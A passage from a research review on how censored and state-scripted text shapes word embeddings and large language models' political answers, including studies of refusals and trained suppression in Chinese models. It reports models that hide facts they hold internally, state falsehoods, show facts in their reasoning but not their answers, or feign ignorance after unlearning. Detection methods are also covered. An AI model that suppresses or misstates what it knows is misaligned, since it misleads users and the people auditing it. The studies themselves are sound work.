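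The two sets of vectors led to different errors, however. All three classifiers rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively, and headlines about Party leaders more positively, with Baidu Baike's vectors than with Wikipedia's. For example, the human labelers and the naive Bayes classifier with Wikipedia's vectors rated the headline "Tsai Ing-wen: Hope Hong Kong Can Enjoy Democracy as Taiwan Does" positive, but the same classifier rated it negative with Baidu Baike's vectors. Wikipedia's vectors also caused errors. With them, the classifier gave a positive rating to a headline about whether freedom was to blame for cancel culture, which the human labelers and the Baidu Baike version rated negative.

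The effect was weaker in the headline classifiers than in the embeddings. The classifiers showed no consistent difference on social control, surveillance, the Party or historical events. When Yang and Roberts put the neutral headlines back, the differences on freedom and collective action were no longer significant in the neural network, their most accurate classifier. The more favorable ratings for Party leaders persisted in all three classifiers, which makes them the most dependable finding in the headline experiment.

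### Was censorship the cause?

The two encyclopedias differ in more than censorship. Baidu Baike's text had 745 million words and Wikipedia's had 223 million, a large gap but much smaller than the sixteenfold gap in number of articles. Their contributors live in different places and write differently. Li and colleagues converted Wikipedia's traditional characters to simplified ones before training, but this does not change a Taiwanese writer's word choices or views on elections.

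Some of the results may also have a non-political explanation in the word lists. The representative word for social control, *weiwen*, is short for "maintaining stability", and "stability" is one of the positive propaganda words. The two will often appear together in mainland text whether or not the writer approves of the policy. The general dictionary gave a similar result for this category, so this overlap probably doesn't explain the whole result.

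The *People's Daily* helps to rule out style as the explanation. Newspapers and encyclopedias are written differently, yet in 17 of the 20 comparisons the *People's Daily* differed from Wikipedia in the same direction as Baidu Baike did. But both controlled corpora come from the mainland and are about three times as long as Wikipedia's, so size or geography could still explain the shared differences. Some of the resemblance between the two may also come from the state outlets that Baidu Baike's editors have to cite on political pages, rather than from anything the censors removed.

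Yang and Roberts say that they cannot isolate the effect of censorship. Censorship influences who becomes an editor, what editors know, and which edits survive, so nobody can say what an uncensored Baidu Baike would contain. A stricter comparison could use only articles on the same subjects and cut both corpora to the same length, but the corpora would still have different authors.

Researchers can separate deletion from these other causes by removing text from a single corpus. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) did this in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, using 20 years of *New York Times* articles to study gender stereotypes rather than censorship. In the original vectors, male words were closer to science and female words to the arts. The researchers estimated how much each article contributed to this association, removed the most influential ones, and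 retrained the vectors. With word2vec, removing 10,000 articles, less than 1% of the corpus, reduced the association's effect size from 1.35 to 0.11.

Across the two corpora and two association tests that Brunet and colleagues used, 38 of 40 targeted deletions changed the measured bias significantly, compared with only 2 of 36 random ones. Selective removal can therefore create a strong slant without adding any text. But the researchers chose articles for their effect on the measurement. A censor who removes articles by subject would probably need to delete more to change an association as much.

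Their work is also a reason for caution about Yang and Roberts's smaller numbers. When they retrained the same algorithm on the same *New York Times* text with different random starts, the gender effect size varied with a standard deviation of about 0.12. Yang and Roberts had one released embedding per corpus, and their randomization test does not measure this variation. The two effect sizes are calculated differently, but a difference of 0.14 for historical events could easily be noise, while 1.39 for the Party could not. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the association test systematically overestimates bias. That proof concerns the original test on a single embedding, and comparing two embeddings may cancel some of the error.

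### Words that have no vector

The method measures how a corpus discusses a subject, so it works poorly when censors have removed all or nearly all mention of that subject. Word2vec skips rare words, and Ecosyste.ms' *Chinese Word Vectors*, a copy of the documentation for the released embeddings, gives a minimum of ten occurrences. If censors left a dissident's name in only nine places, the name would have no vector, and Yang and Roberts's method would drop it from the comparison.

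Brunet and colleagues found that deletions move the vectors of rare words the most. If a partly censored name barely passes the minimum, its vector may therefore depend on a handful of surviving sentences. This is one plausible reason for the odd result on negative figures.

A few censored names would be very hard to find by listing the words that one corpus has and the other lacks, because the list would be too long. Li and colleagues counted about 5.4 million different words in Baidu Baike and 2.1 million in Wikipedia. At least 3.3 million words in the censored encyclopedia are therefore missing from the open one, nearly all of them presumably because Wikipedia's text is shorter.

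### Why one embedding cannot reveal its own slant

"Democracy" might have a score of −0.48 in the corpus discussed earlier because censors removed every favorable article, because its writers sincerely distrust democracy, or because it contains many accurate reports about failed elections. All three could produce the same vector, because training combines every occurrence of a word into one list of numbers and keeps no record of who wrote each sentence or which sentences were deleted. Someone who had only this embedding could see the association but could not tell whether it was slanted.

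Ordinary quality tests do not help detect censorship. Researchers often test an embedding with analogies, such as asking which city is to France as Madrid is to Spain. Li and colleagues found that the *People's Daily* vectors scored 92.5% on questions about national capitals, compared with 70.6% for Baidu Baike and 59.7% for Wikipedia. The *People's Daily* is the most tightly controlled of these sources, but it did best because a political newspaper mentions capitals constantly. The same vectors scored only 1.9% on history questions about topics such as dynasties and emperors. Censorship need not be the cause, since newspapers seldom write about emperors. In Brunet and colleagues' experiment, the targeted deletions did not significantly change the analogy scores.

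A program can search a single embedding for suspicious associations without being given a list of them. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) describes one that finds groups of names and the words unusually close to each group. It uncovered racial, religious and age stereotypes, among others. But the names came from US Social Security records, and people had to judge whether the associations matched known stereotypes. The paper also argues that finding no biases is evidence that the embedding has none. That reasoning is risky for censorship, because deleting one side of a controversy may leave fewer striking associations to find.

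Comparing two embeddings shows where they differ, but a difference alone is not evidence of slant. *Identification of Biased Terms in News Articles* (2021) compared embeddings trained on different news outlets and examined the words whose vectors differed most. Only about 15% of them could plausibly introduce bias, or 25% after the researchers set aside names and very short words. Words that people had already identified as biased differed slightly less between outlets than the vocabulary as a whole. Yang and Roberts avoided this problem by choosing beforehand which words to compare, using what political scientists knew about Chinese propaganda. They also had to choose which encyclopedia to treat as the reference, because the calculation is symmetrical and could equally well be used to describe Wikipedia as slanted against the Party.

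### Later work

Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, used the same contrast to train a classifier to distinguish "sanitized" text, meaning what remains after censorship and self-censorship, from other Chinese text. It was right 91% of the time. According to Lantern's summary of the paper, the researchers trained it on 587,819 articles from Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia and measured the 91% accuracy on news articles. The accuracy on news makes it less likely that the classifier had merely learned the two encyclopedias' house styles, but it may still be recognizing mainland writing in general, of which censorship is only one feature. Ahmed and colleagues used the classifier mainly to examine the answers of large language models.

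Their classifier can assess a passage without a second version to compare it with, which an embedding comparison cannot do. It still depends on a comparison made during training, when it learned from labeled examples that people supplied from both censored and uncensored sources. A model trained on Baidu Baike alone would have no examples from uncensored sources.

Yang's later research suggests that this lack of examples has practical consequences. *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* describes an "authoritarian data problem" in which people who fear punishment write cautiously, so their text contains less useful information for training AI. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reports an experiment in which AI systems that censor text became less accurate as earlier censorship and repression increased. More data did not easily solve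 the problem, but material from freer countries could improve the systems. They were built to detect forbidden speech, not gaps in their own training data, but heavy censorship seems to have removed the examples they needed to detect such speech.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Chinese. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) provides 118 million state media articles in many languages, which researchers could use for a wider test. It labels each outlet by its type of state control but does not judge whether the articles are true. Researchers could train embeddings on each country's articles, but they would still need a reference corpus in the same language. Such a corpus may not exist where a government controls most of what people publish.

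## How state-controlled text changes the answers of large models

Yang and Roberts could compare a controlled corpus with an open one because each set of word embeddings came from a single encyclopedia. A large language model learns from text in many languages, and no government controls most of it, so state-controlled text might have little effect on the model's answers. Waight and colleagues tested this possibility in six studies, published in *Nature* in May 2026. In five, they traced Chinese state text from the web into training data and then into models' answers. In the sixth, they looked for the same pattern in 37 other countries.

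The six studies test how state-controlled text reaches a model and how it changes the model's answers. None of them involved asking a model whether its training data had been censored, so they are not evidence of recognition at any level. Waight and colleagues concede that each study's results have other possible explanations, and they base their conclusion on all six together.

### State text in a web corpus

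The researchers began with text they knew the Chinese state had shaped. They used 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that their earlier work had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and carries approved news.

They then searched for this text in CulturaX, a public training corpus drawn from Common Crawl. Its Chinese part has about 189 million documents. A program scored each pair of documents from 0 to 1 by the five-word sequences they shared, and counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. This threshold is low because a web page often surrounds a copied passage with advertisements and other articles. Two assistants checked a sample by hand. Among the weakest matches, with scores between 0.2 and 0.3, one saw signs of copying in 86% of pairs and the other in 95%.

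More than 3.1 million documents matched state text, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The share was higher among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword. Documents about soccer and the weather matched at about the overall rate.

The researchers compared state text with Chinese Wikipedia after a referee for *Nature* warned that readers might think 1.64% was small. The documents that matched state text outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia's website by about 41 to 1. That ratio is probably too high, because the makers of CulturaX removed duplicates and may have kept another site's copy of a Wikipedia article instead of the original. When the researchers searched for the text of 745,640 Wikipedia articles in the same way as for state text, they found matches in 0.13% of the corpus, which makes state text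 about 12 times as common.

Most of the matched documents share only some passages with a state article. Waight and colleagues think crawlers collected some of this text from newspapers that had to print it, but that more of it spread as people across the Chinese internet repeated the state's standard phrases. The 1.64% is therefore a better measure of how far the state's wording has spread than of how many complete scripted articles a model is trained on.

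### How copying removes the source

Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from a government website or one of the 3,383 Chinese news websites on the researchers' list, compared with 7.64% of all Chinese documents in the corpus. The true share of matched documents is probably somewhat higher, since no list of such sites is complete. The ten websites with the most matches include Xinhua and the central government's site, but also the sites of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer, and a site for reading fiction.

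This makes level 3 and level 4 recognition harder. If a model learned the official story about Orlec from a machine manufacturer's website, nothing on the site would indicate that it came from a controlled press. Models also usually train on a page's text without its address. Copying makes one government script look like many independent reports, so a model that trusted an account because it appeared on hundreds of unrelated sites would trust the script.

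Some traces of the source survive. Many scripted articles open with a line crediting Xinhua, and a website that copies the whole article may keep that line. The wording also gives clues, since a standard statistical method could pick out 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were typical of state text and uncommon elsewhere in the corpus. But the researchers had labeled which documents came from the state, and a model gets no such labels during pretraining. A model trained on a lot of text about Chinese propaganda might recognize the style without them, but the six studies did not test this.

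### Phrases that commercial models have memorized

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data secret, so the researchers could not search it. Instead, they gave commercial models the first ten words of each of those 1,000 phrases and compared each continuation with the real ending. They counted a phrase as memorized if changing fewer than 40% of the characters would turn the continuation into the real ending.

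The five models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, had memorized between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. These rates were at least as high as the rates for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX, many of which were copyright notices and other boilerplate that many websites repeat.

The models probably completed the state phrases because they had seen them in training, rather than by guessing from the formulaic style of official Chinese. The researchers counted the different endings that followed each ten-word opening in about 9.5 million web documents. Only 6% of the state openings always had the same ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones, so the state phrases were harder to guess.

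A model could still have learned these phrases as slogans without reading any scripted articles. The researchers therefore also gave the models the first half of random three-sentence passages from 6,499 articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. The models reproduced the rest in 37 cases, 26 of them by Claude Opus. Some of these passages were condolence telegrams, which follow a template. Others contained details that a model could hardly guess, such as the new interest rates that China's central bank announced in May 2015.

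### Training a model on scripted news

The third study is the only one in which the researchers changed a model's training text and measured the result. They used Llama 2 13B, a small model from Meta that anyone can download and that had seen very little Chinese. They continued the pretraining of separate copies on three kinds of Chinese text:

- scripted news;
- other news from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length;
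- general web text from CulturaX, without the documents that resembled state text.

They then trained every copy to answer questions, using the same mostly English examples. GPT-4o judged whether each copy's answers to 144 questions about China were more favorable than those of a Llama model given no extra Chinese text.

After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favorable answer almost 80% of the time when questioned in Chinese. The other two kinds of text had the same effect, but a weaker one. Since the unscripted news covered similar subjects in the same years, the government's own wording seems to have had an effect beyond that of ordinary Chinese news. The table shows the answers to two of the questions after 64,000 examples.

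| Added training text | "Is China an autocracy?" | "Are Chinese local elections fair and just?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government | To a certain extent |
| General web text | Yes, under the Communist Party | Yes, under a "multi-party system" |
| Unscripted state news | No, it has a hybrid system | Yes, but candidates need the government's approval |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy | Yes, and the government severely punishes misconduct |

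The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favorable, not by how much, so a slight but consistent shift would score as high as a large one. When the researchers also had GPT-4o rate each answer by itself, scripted news again produced the largest increase in favorable answers.

One referee objected that the experiment was unrealistic because commercial models are trained on state text mixed with neutral and critical writing, while this small model was given a concentrated dose of state text near the end of its training. Waight and colleagues agreed that they could not reproduce commercial training, and they warn that text added late in training probably influences a model more. They found similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, but that experiment had the same weakness. The study is good evidence that scripted news *can* change a model's answers, but it doesn't estimate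 how much scripted news has changed the answers of GPT or Claude.

### Why the language of the question matters

The researchers also asked the Llama model the questions about China in other languages. The scripted news was in simplified Chinese, and its effect was strongest in that script. It was also strong in traditional Chinese and Japanese, weaker in Korean, and weaker still in languages such as Russian and Spanish. Answers in English became more favorable too, but less so than those in Chinese.

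This order roughly follows how many tokens each language shares with simplified Chinese. A token is the unit in which a model reads text, such as a character or part of a word. Training on a Chinese article mainly changes how the model continues Chinese tokens. Japanese uses many of the same characters, so the model uses some of what it learned from the article when it answers a question in Japanese. A question in English shares almost no tokens with the article. Earlier research that Waight and colleagues cite similarly found that a model's factual answers in two languages agree more often when the languages share more vocabulary.

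The separation is only partial, because a model uses many of the same internal components for every language. The referee who called the experiment unrealistic was also not surprised that models answer political questions differently in Chinese and English, and cited earlier papers that had reported this. Waight and colleagues replied that the result was not obvious, because text in other languages could have diluted the slant through the shared components, and so could post-training, whose effects carry over from one language to another.

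The supply of text also matters. When most speakers of a language live in one country, a government that controls the press there controls much of what is written in that language about the country's politics. It has much less control over what foreigners write about those politics in English.

### Asking in Chinese and in English

If Chinese state text has influenced commercial models, they should describe China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English. The fourth study first tested this on GPT-3.5 in November 2023, with questions such as whether a leader was a dictator or an institution was corrupt. The researchers translated the answers so that both answers to each question were in the same language. Nine assistants then chose the more favorable answer without knowing which language each was originally in.

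For questions about China, the assistants chose the answer originally given in Chinese as the more favorable one 75.3% of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8%, which is close to chance. Most assistants still agreed on which answer was more favorable for many of these other questions, but they chose the Chinese answer about as often as the English one. The language of a question changed GPT-3.5's answers on many subjects, but it shifted them consistently in one direction only for questions about China.

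The researchers then used language models to judge four models' answers to 828 questions about six countries. On questions about China, the answer in Chinese was more favorable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The larger model from each company had the stronger slant. Answers about Russia and North Korea also tended to be more favorable in Chinese, while answers about the United States and Britain showed no clear pattern. Correcting the judges' ratings with a sample of human ratings made little difference.

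In the fifth study, the researchers used questions real people had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. They took 822 from WildChat, a collection of conversations people had agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT's models. A referee pointed out that these volunteers may not be typical users. The published study also includes 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, and all the models again gave more favorable answers in Chinese.

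Only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat concerned Chinese politics. In almost half of the 98 that the researchers examined, users asked the model to write something, such as a school essay, and in 30% they asked for information or an opinion. Slanted text from the model can therefore reach people who have never used it, and if someone publishes that text, it can end up in a later model's training data.

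Chinese and English answers could differ for reasons other than state media. People who write in Chinese may sincerely think better of China's government than people who write in English do. Post-training could also contribute. In the Llama experiment, the effect of the added text shrank when the researchers translated the question-answering examples into Chinese. If a company does most of its post-training in English, that may explain part of the gap between languages.

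### A second account in the same model

Model A's training data contained only the official report about Orlec. The commercial models in these studies have an advantage because their training data also includes what people wrote about China in countries where its censors have no power. Suppose Model A's corpus had contained the official report in the local language and survivors' memoirs in English. The model might still answer that the authorities drained the reservoir when asked in the local language, but answer that the dam failed and three hundred people died when asked in English.

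Such a model would not fit the description of Model B either, because nobody trained it to hide the deaths. It would have learned two accounts, and the language of the question would influence which one it gave. It could reach level 4 by comparing the two accounts and working out which was more credible. But each answer would look complete by itself, so the model might never compare them unless someone asked it to.

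The studies do not show whether real models can detect censorship by comparing languages. The researchers measured how favorable the answers were, and a model can answer more favorably in Chinese without leaving out any facts. Even a clear contradiction between languages would be only a warning sign, because it does not show which account a government controlled. Comparing languages also helps only with subjects that foreigners wrote about. They have written a great deal about Xi Jinping, but probably very little about most local disasters.

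### Press freedom in 37 countries

For the sixth study, the researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. They asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries, their institutions and their leaders, in the national language and in English. They compared the results with each country's score in Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

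The models tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favorably in the country's own language than in English. For countries with the freest press, such as Norway and Estonia, the answers were about equally favorable in both languages, or slightly less favorable in the national one.

This is only a correlation. Countries with a controlled press also differ from other countries in wealth, in how much text they put online and in what their citizens think of the government. When the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same 37 languages, the pattern mostly disappeared, so these languages do not simply produce kinder answers about every country. Other measures of media freedom gave similar results. The pattern was much weaker for questions about leaders, particularly with Claude, which often avoids judging politicians.

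They also tested a subject that has little to do with propaganda, asking three models at what age children should receive various vaccine doses, in the main language of each of 59 countries. The models most often gave the American schedule, whatever the language. For doses on which a country's schedule differed from the American one, GPT-4o gave the local answer more often when a larger share of the language's speakers lived in that country. The researchers estimate that it gave the local answer about 17% of the time if the share was 98%, but 8% if it was 60%. Ordinary public health information can therefore make a model's answers depend on language, even without censorship.

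### Results for current models

The main tests in the *Nature* paper used models from 2023 and 2024. Messing (2026), one of the paper's authors, reports that the team repeated them on current models. All of these models still gave more favorable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the newer models tended to be more positive in Chinese than the older ones. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favorable answers in the national language was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

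The newer models also completed far more of the state phrases than the older ones. Messing expected this, since larger models memorize more of everything. Current models therefore contain more of the exact wording that could help them identify state text, if they can use it that way.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a current model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was the most favorable to China of nine models in both Chinese and English. Its English answers contained official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". So comparing its answers in the two languages would reveal less than it does for GPT or Claude. The test can't show whether the favorability comes from DeepSeek's corpus or from post-training that taught the model what to say.

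### English as the reference

Most of these comparisons treat English as the neutral language. The flyingpenguin blog post *State Media Control Influences LLMs* (2026) objects that the criteria the paper applies to Chinese state media fit American national narratives in English-language sources just as well. The post's example is the standard account of George Washington and slavery.

The paper partly agrees, stating that any large institution, including companies and religious groups, could influence models in this way. The researchers also repeated the 37-country study with Spanish and then Chinese in place of English as the reference language. The results held, except for Claude Sonnet when Chinese was the reference. The link with press freedom therefore doesn't depend on treating English as neutral. But the tests comparing Chinese and English answers show only that the two sets differ,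 and some of that difference could come from a slant in the English answers. This concern seems reasonable because the models often give the American vaccine schedule to people in other countries.

### Added text and deleted text

The first three studies deal with text that the state added. A program can find scripted articles in a corpus by matching their wording, but it cannot find reports that censors removed. Waight and colleagues expect their figures to be too low even for added text, because scripts and an official app are only two of the ways the Chinese state influences what people write.

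In the Llama experiment, general Chinese web text made the model more favorable to China even though the researchers had removed documents that resembled state articles. Censorship may explain part of this result, since censors had already deleted criticism from much of the Chinese web, and the remaining text would be more favorable on average. Sincere patriotism or state text that the matching program missed would have the same effect. The comparisons between languages presumably reflect both deleted and added text, but they cannot separate their effects.

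## Telling missing knowledge from trained silence

DeepSeek V4 Pro's favorable answers about China could come from its corpus or from post-training, and nobody can tell which by reading them. The same problem arose with Model A, which had never read about the deaths at Orlec, and Model B, which had learned to deny them. Asking the question once isn't enough to tell such models apart. The table lists four tests and what each model would probably do.

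| Test | Model A (missing knowledge) | Model B (trained suppression) |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about Orlec | Repeats the official report | Repeats the official report, refuses or changes the subject |
| Ask many times | Never describes the deaths, except by a lucky guess | Occasionally describes the deaths |
| Ask the version from before post-training | Repeats the official report | Often describes the deaths |
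| Show the model its own answer and ask if it is accurate | Says yes | Often says no |

### Refusals

A refusal suggests suppression because few web pages answer a question by apologizing as an AI assistant, and models learn to do that mainly in post-training. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

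Some of these refusals could still come from gaps in the training data, since decades of censorship have left little Chinese text about protests. Pan and Xu reasoned that a model lacking such text should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but the gap was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused far less on 30 less sensitive subjects, such as Mao Zedong and China's Charity Law, so weaker technology probably doesn't explain the refusals.

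Pan and Xu conclude that training data may explain part of the difference but cannot explain all of it. The language comparison has a weakness, because Chinese developers also choose their models' English training text. If the developers dropped foreign news sites under the 5% screening rule, their models would lack the same facts in both languages. Pan and Xu also counted phrases such as "I do not know" as refusals, but such an answer could be accurate if the model lacked the knowledge.

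A better comparison gives the same model different requests. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that Chinese-developed models refused otherwise identical requests more often when they concerned China than when they concerned a foreign or fictional country. A model that can do a task for an invented country can presumably do it for China, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the refusal. These models were especially likely to refuse requests that involved mobilizing people, even peacefully and in support of the government, which matches the rule China's human censors followed in 2014.

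Avoidance can also start before post-training. Noels and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ahmed and Knockel in which even Western models avoided topics forbidden in China when asked in simplified Chinese, but not in traditional Chinese. The most likely cause is censored text in their training data. Fortune (2026) also notes that recent studies of Chinese influence on American models do not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated the companies that built them.

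### Who or what refused

A refusal may not come from the model. Noels and colleagues sorted refusals into three kinds when they analyzed 156,486 descriptions of 2,371 political figures by 14 models, in the six official UN languages. Some requests returned an error message. Others returned a canned text, which the researchers identified because it repeated the same words for many different questions. The rest were refusals that the model had apparently composed itself.

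Error messages and canned texts suggest that a separate filter blocked the question or the answer. They don't show what the model knows, because the user never sees what it would have written. Refusals that the model writes itself are more informative, but some honestly reflect missing knowledge. When Noels and colleagues misspelled the name of Clara Petacci, Mussolini's mistress, the French model Mistral replied that it relied only on its training data up to 2023. They counted this as a refusal and suggest that such caution may be a form of censorship, since the model could have invented an answer. That seems too suspicious, because developers should want a model to admit ignorance.

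They found hard censorship in models from several countries:

- The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia.
- The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often about Chinese figures than about others.
- Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries.

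Missing knowledge explains this pattern poorly. A Russian company's model has probably read more about Russian politicians than about Brazilian ones, so if ignorance caused the refusals, it should refuse questions about the Brazilians more often.

### Omissions and false answers

Soft censorship is harder to interpret. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model left out a crime or achievement that at least 80% of the models mentioned. Anthropic's Claude, YandexGPT and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan tended to omit the most, but they also wrote shorter answers. Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left things out, so counting only refusals would have made it look open. The evidence about Chinese figures is limited, though, because in English enough models agreed on an alleged crime for only 9 of the 57 people born in China.

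False answers are just as ambiguous. In Pan and Xu's study, between 8% and 22% of the Chinese models' answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Pan and Xu treat such inventions as a sign of censorship, but acknowledge that a model may also invent things when it has little training data. The error about Liu looks more like missing knowledge, since it doesn't match anything the Chinese government says about him. By contrast, a model asked about internet censorship gave the official position, that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law". It could have learned this either from state media in its corpus or in post-training.

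Research on unlearning, which means training a finished model to forget something, also shows that these signs can be misleading. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested nine unlearning methods. After one method made a model forget the painkiller Vioxx, the model confidently invented a description of it. Another method trained models to say "I don't know", but their answers to multiple-choice questions showed that they had kept much of the knowledge. Gu and colleagues call this "masked knowledge".

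Researchers also added "I don't know" to the choices in a multiple-choice test, then replaced it with an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California. Some models that had often chosen "I don't know" chose the weather sentence about as often, so they were apparently choosing a position on the list rather than admitting ignorance. A model may therefore invent a confident answer after losing the knowledge, or say "I don't know" while still having it.

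### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, after discarding any that at least one of three American models treated as unsafe. R1 answered these prompts without writing out its reasoning. The answer was a stock statement favorable to China in 97.3% of cases and a refusal in 2.7%. R1 did this even when people ran it on their own computers, so an outside filter can't have been the cause.

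Naseh and colleagues then translated the prompts. R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. If missing knowledge were the cause, the rate should have been highest in Farsi, which probably has the least text about Chinese politics of the three languages. They suggest that the rates differ because R1's censorship training focused more on some languages than others.

DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored only 13.4% of the same prompts. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers had chosen prompts that R1 censored. V3 had also been post-trained, so it doesn't show how the model answered before post-training, and its uncensored answers might still be inaccurate. But if the two models learned from mostly the same text, as seems likely, a gap in that text can't explain why R1 gave stock answers so much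 more often.

Naseh and colleagues also found that a little training can suppress a subject. They trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 examples of censored answers about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan, and also censored more questions on other sensitive Chinese subjects. Its mathematics and science scores hardly fell. Thirty examples are very unlikely to have erased what the model had learned about Taiwan in pretraining, so this is probably a clear case of trained suppression.

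R1 sometimes writes out its reasoning on sensitive topics. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an audit in which DeepSeek returned an error or an empty answer for only 12 of 646 politically sensitive topics. The researchers compared its written reasoning with its final answers and found the largest discrepancies on political prompts, especially those about the Chinese government or mobilizing people. A fact that appears in the reasoning but not in the answer is one of the most direct signs of suppression, because the model must have had that fact available. Users can check for this sign only when the model writes out reasoning they can read.

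### Before and after post-training

The ideal test would be to ask a model the same questions before and after post-training. Developers of some open models publish both versions, and *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares the two versions of Qwen2.5. The researchers trained the earlier version to reproduce the later version's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The match carried over to other subjects, but not to politically sensitive Chinese ones, where the two versions still differed sharply. The researchers found no such difference when they repeated the procedure with Meta's Llama 2.

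This suggests that post-training changed how Qwen2.5 handles these subjects, because a gap in the corpus would have affected both versions. According to the paper, the comparison cannot show whether the developers intended the change. The comparison also doesn't show that the earlier version knew the facts, because the researchers compared internal activity rather than the accuracy of answers. A correct answer from the earlier version about what happened in 1989 would have been evidence of both.

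### Qwen3's occasional correct answers

Casademunt and colleagues tested the knowledge of two Qwen3 models more directly. They had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions about 12 subjects that Chinese models often censor, such as Falun Gong and the Great Leap Forward. The final test used 90 of the 100 questions that the larger Qwen3 model answered least accurately. To get reference facts, they had GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, answer each question 20 times. They kept facts that appeared at least three times and that another model confirmed, leaving more than 1,500. Each Qwen3 model answered every question ten times.

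| Result | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference facts in an average answer | 44.9% | 14.1% | 82.0% |
| Answers that contradicted at least one fact | 36.6% | 45.4% | 3.9% |
| Refusals | 6.4% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Facts stated more often than contradicted, over ten answers | 68.8% | 26.5% | 97.8% |

An average answer from the larger Qwen3 model included 45% of the facts, but ten answers together included 69%. Some of its other answers contradicted the same kinds of facts. When asked about Uyghur culture, for example, the model usually said that the government protected it, but occasionally described the restrictions accurately.

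Varied answers alone don't prove suppression, since a model that has read little about a subject also answers differently from one attempt to the next. But that model's guesses should contain many different errors and rarely include details such as the Goddess of Democracy, a statue that protesters built in Tiananmen Square in 1989. The statue is one of the reference facts about how people remember the protests. If censors had removed every mention of it from the corpus, the model would not name it even if asked ten times. Qwen3 must have learned the accurate details in its answers during training, so its usual failure to give them needs an explanation other than missing knowledge, and trained suppression is by far the best candidate.

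Casademunt and colleagues also report that other methods, none of which supplied information about the censored subjects, drew out more true answers.

The researchers asked about the best-known aspects of each censored subject, and preferred questions that drew a mixture of true and false answers over ones that the models always refused. This was sensible for studying suppression, but because the questions weren't a random sample, the results don't show how much Qwen3 knows of what it leaves out. The same model might never have learned about a small-town protest that censors erased within hours. Over ten answers, the smaller model neither stated nor contradicted 30% of the facts, and it may not know some of those.

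### Judging its own false answers

The researchers next tested whether the Qwen3 models could tell when their own answers were false. They gave each model its earlier answers, presented as if another model had written them, and asked it to judge their accuracy. The larger model flagged 80.9% of its untruthful answers and accepted 91.7% of its truthful ones. The average of these two rates, called balanced accuracy, was 86.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

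| Judge | Answers by Qwen3-32B | Answers by Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The model that wrote the answers | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The same model, asked directly whether its last answer was inaccurate | 75.3% | 34.4% |

The larger model was nearly as good a judge as the uncensored one, and the smaller model was 13 points worse. These scores would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers left out answers that were partly true and partly false.

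A model might also do well on this test without knowing the facts. The false answers often sound like Chinese government statements, and a model could flag them for their style, much as a classifier can pick out censored text. Style seems less likely to explain another result, which comes from a simple program that Casademunt and colleagues trained to read the models' internal activity. They trained it on unrelated examples in which the model was told to be either accurate or inaccurate. The program separated the true answers from the false ones with 71.3% accuracy for the larger model and 82.7% for the smaller one. They take this as further evidence that the models represent the truth internally even when they state something else.

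Model A would fail this test because it would judge the official report accurate. Self-judgment could therefore help flag suppressed answers, but not beliefs that come from a censored corpus. The Qwen3 models recognized that certain statements were false, and their training data contained the information they needed to do so on these subjects. This does not show that they recognized censorship in that data.

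### When a model explains its own silence

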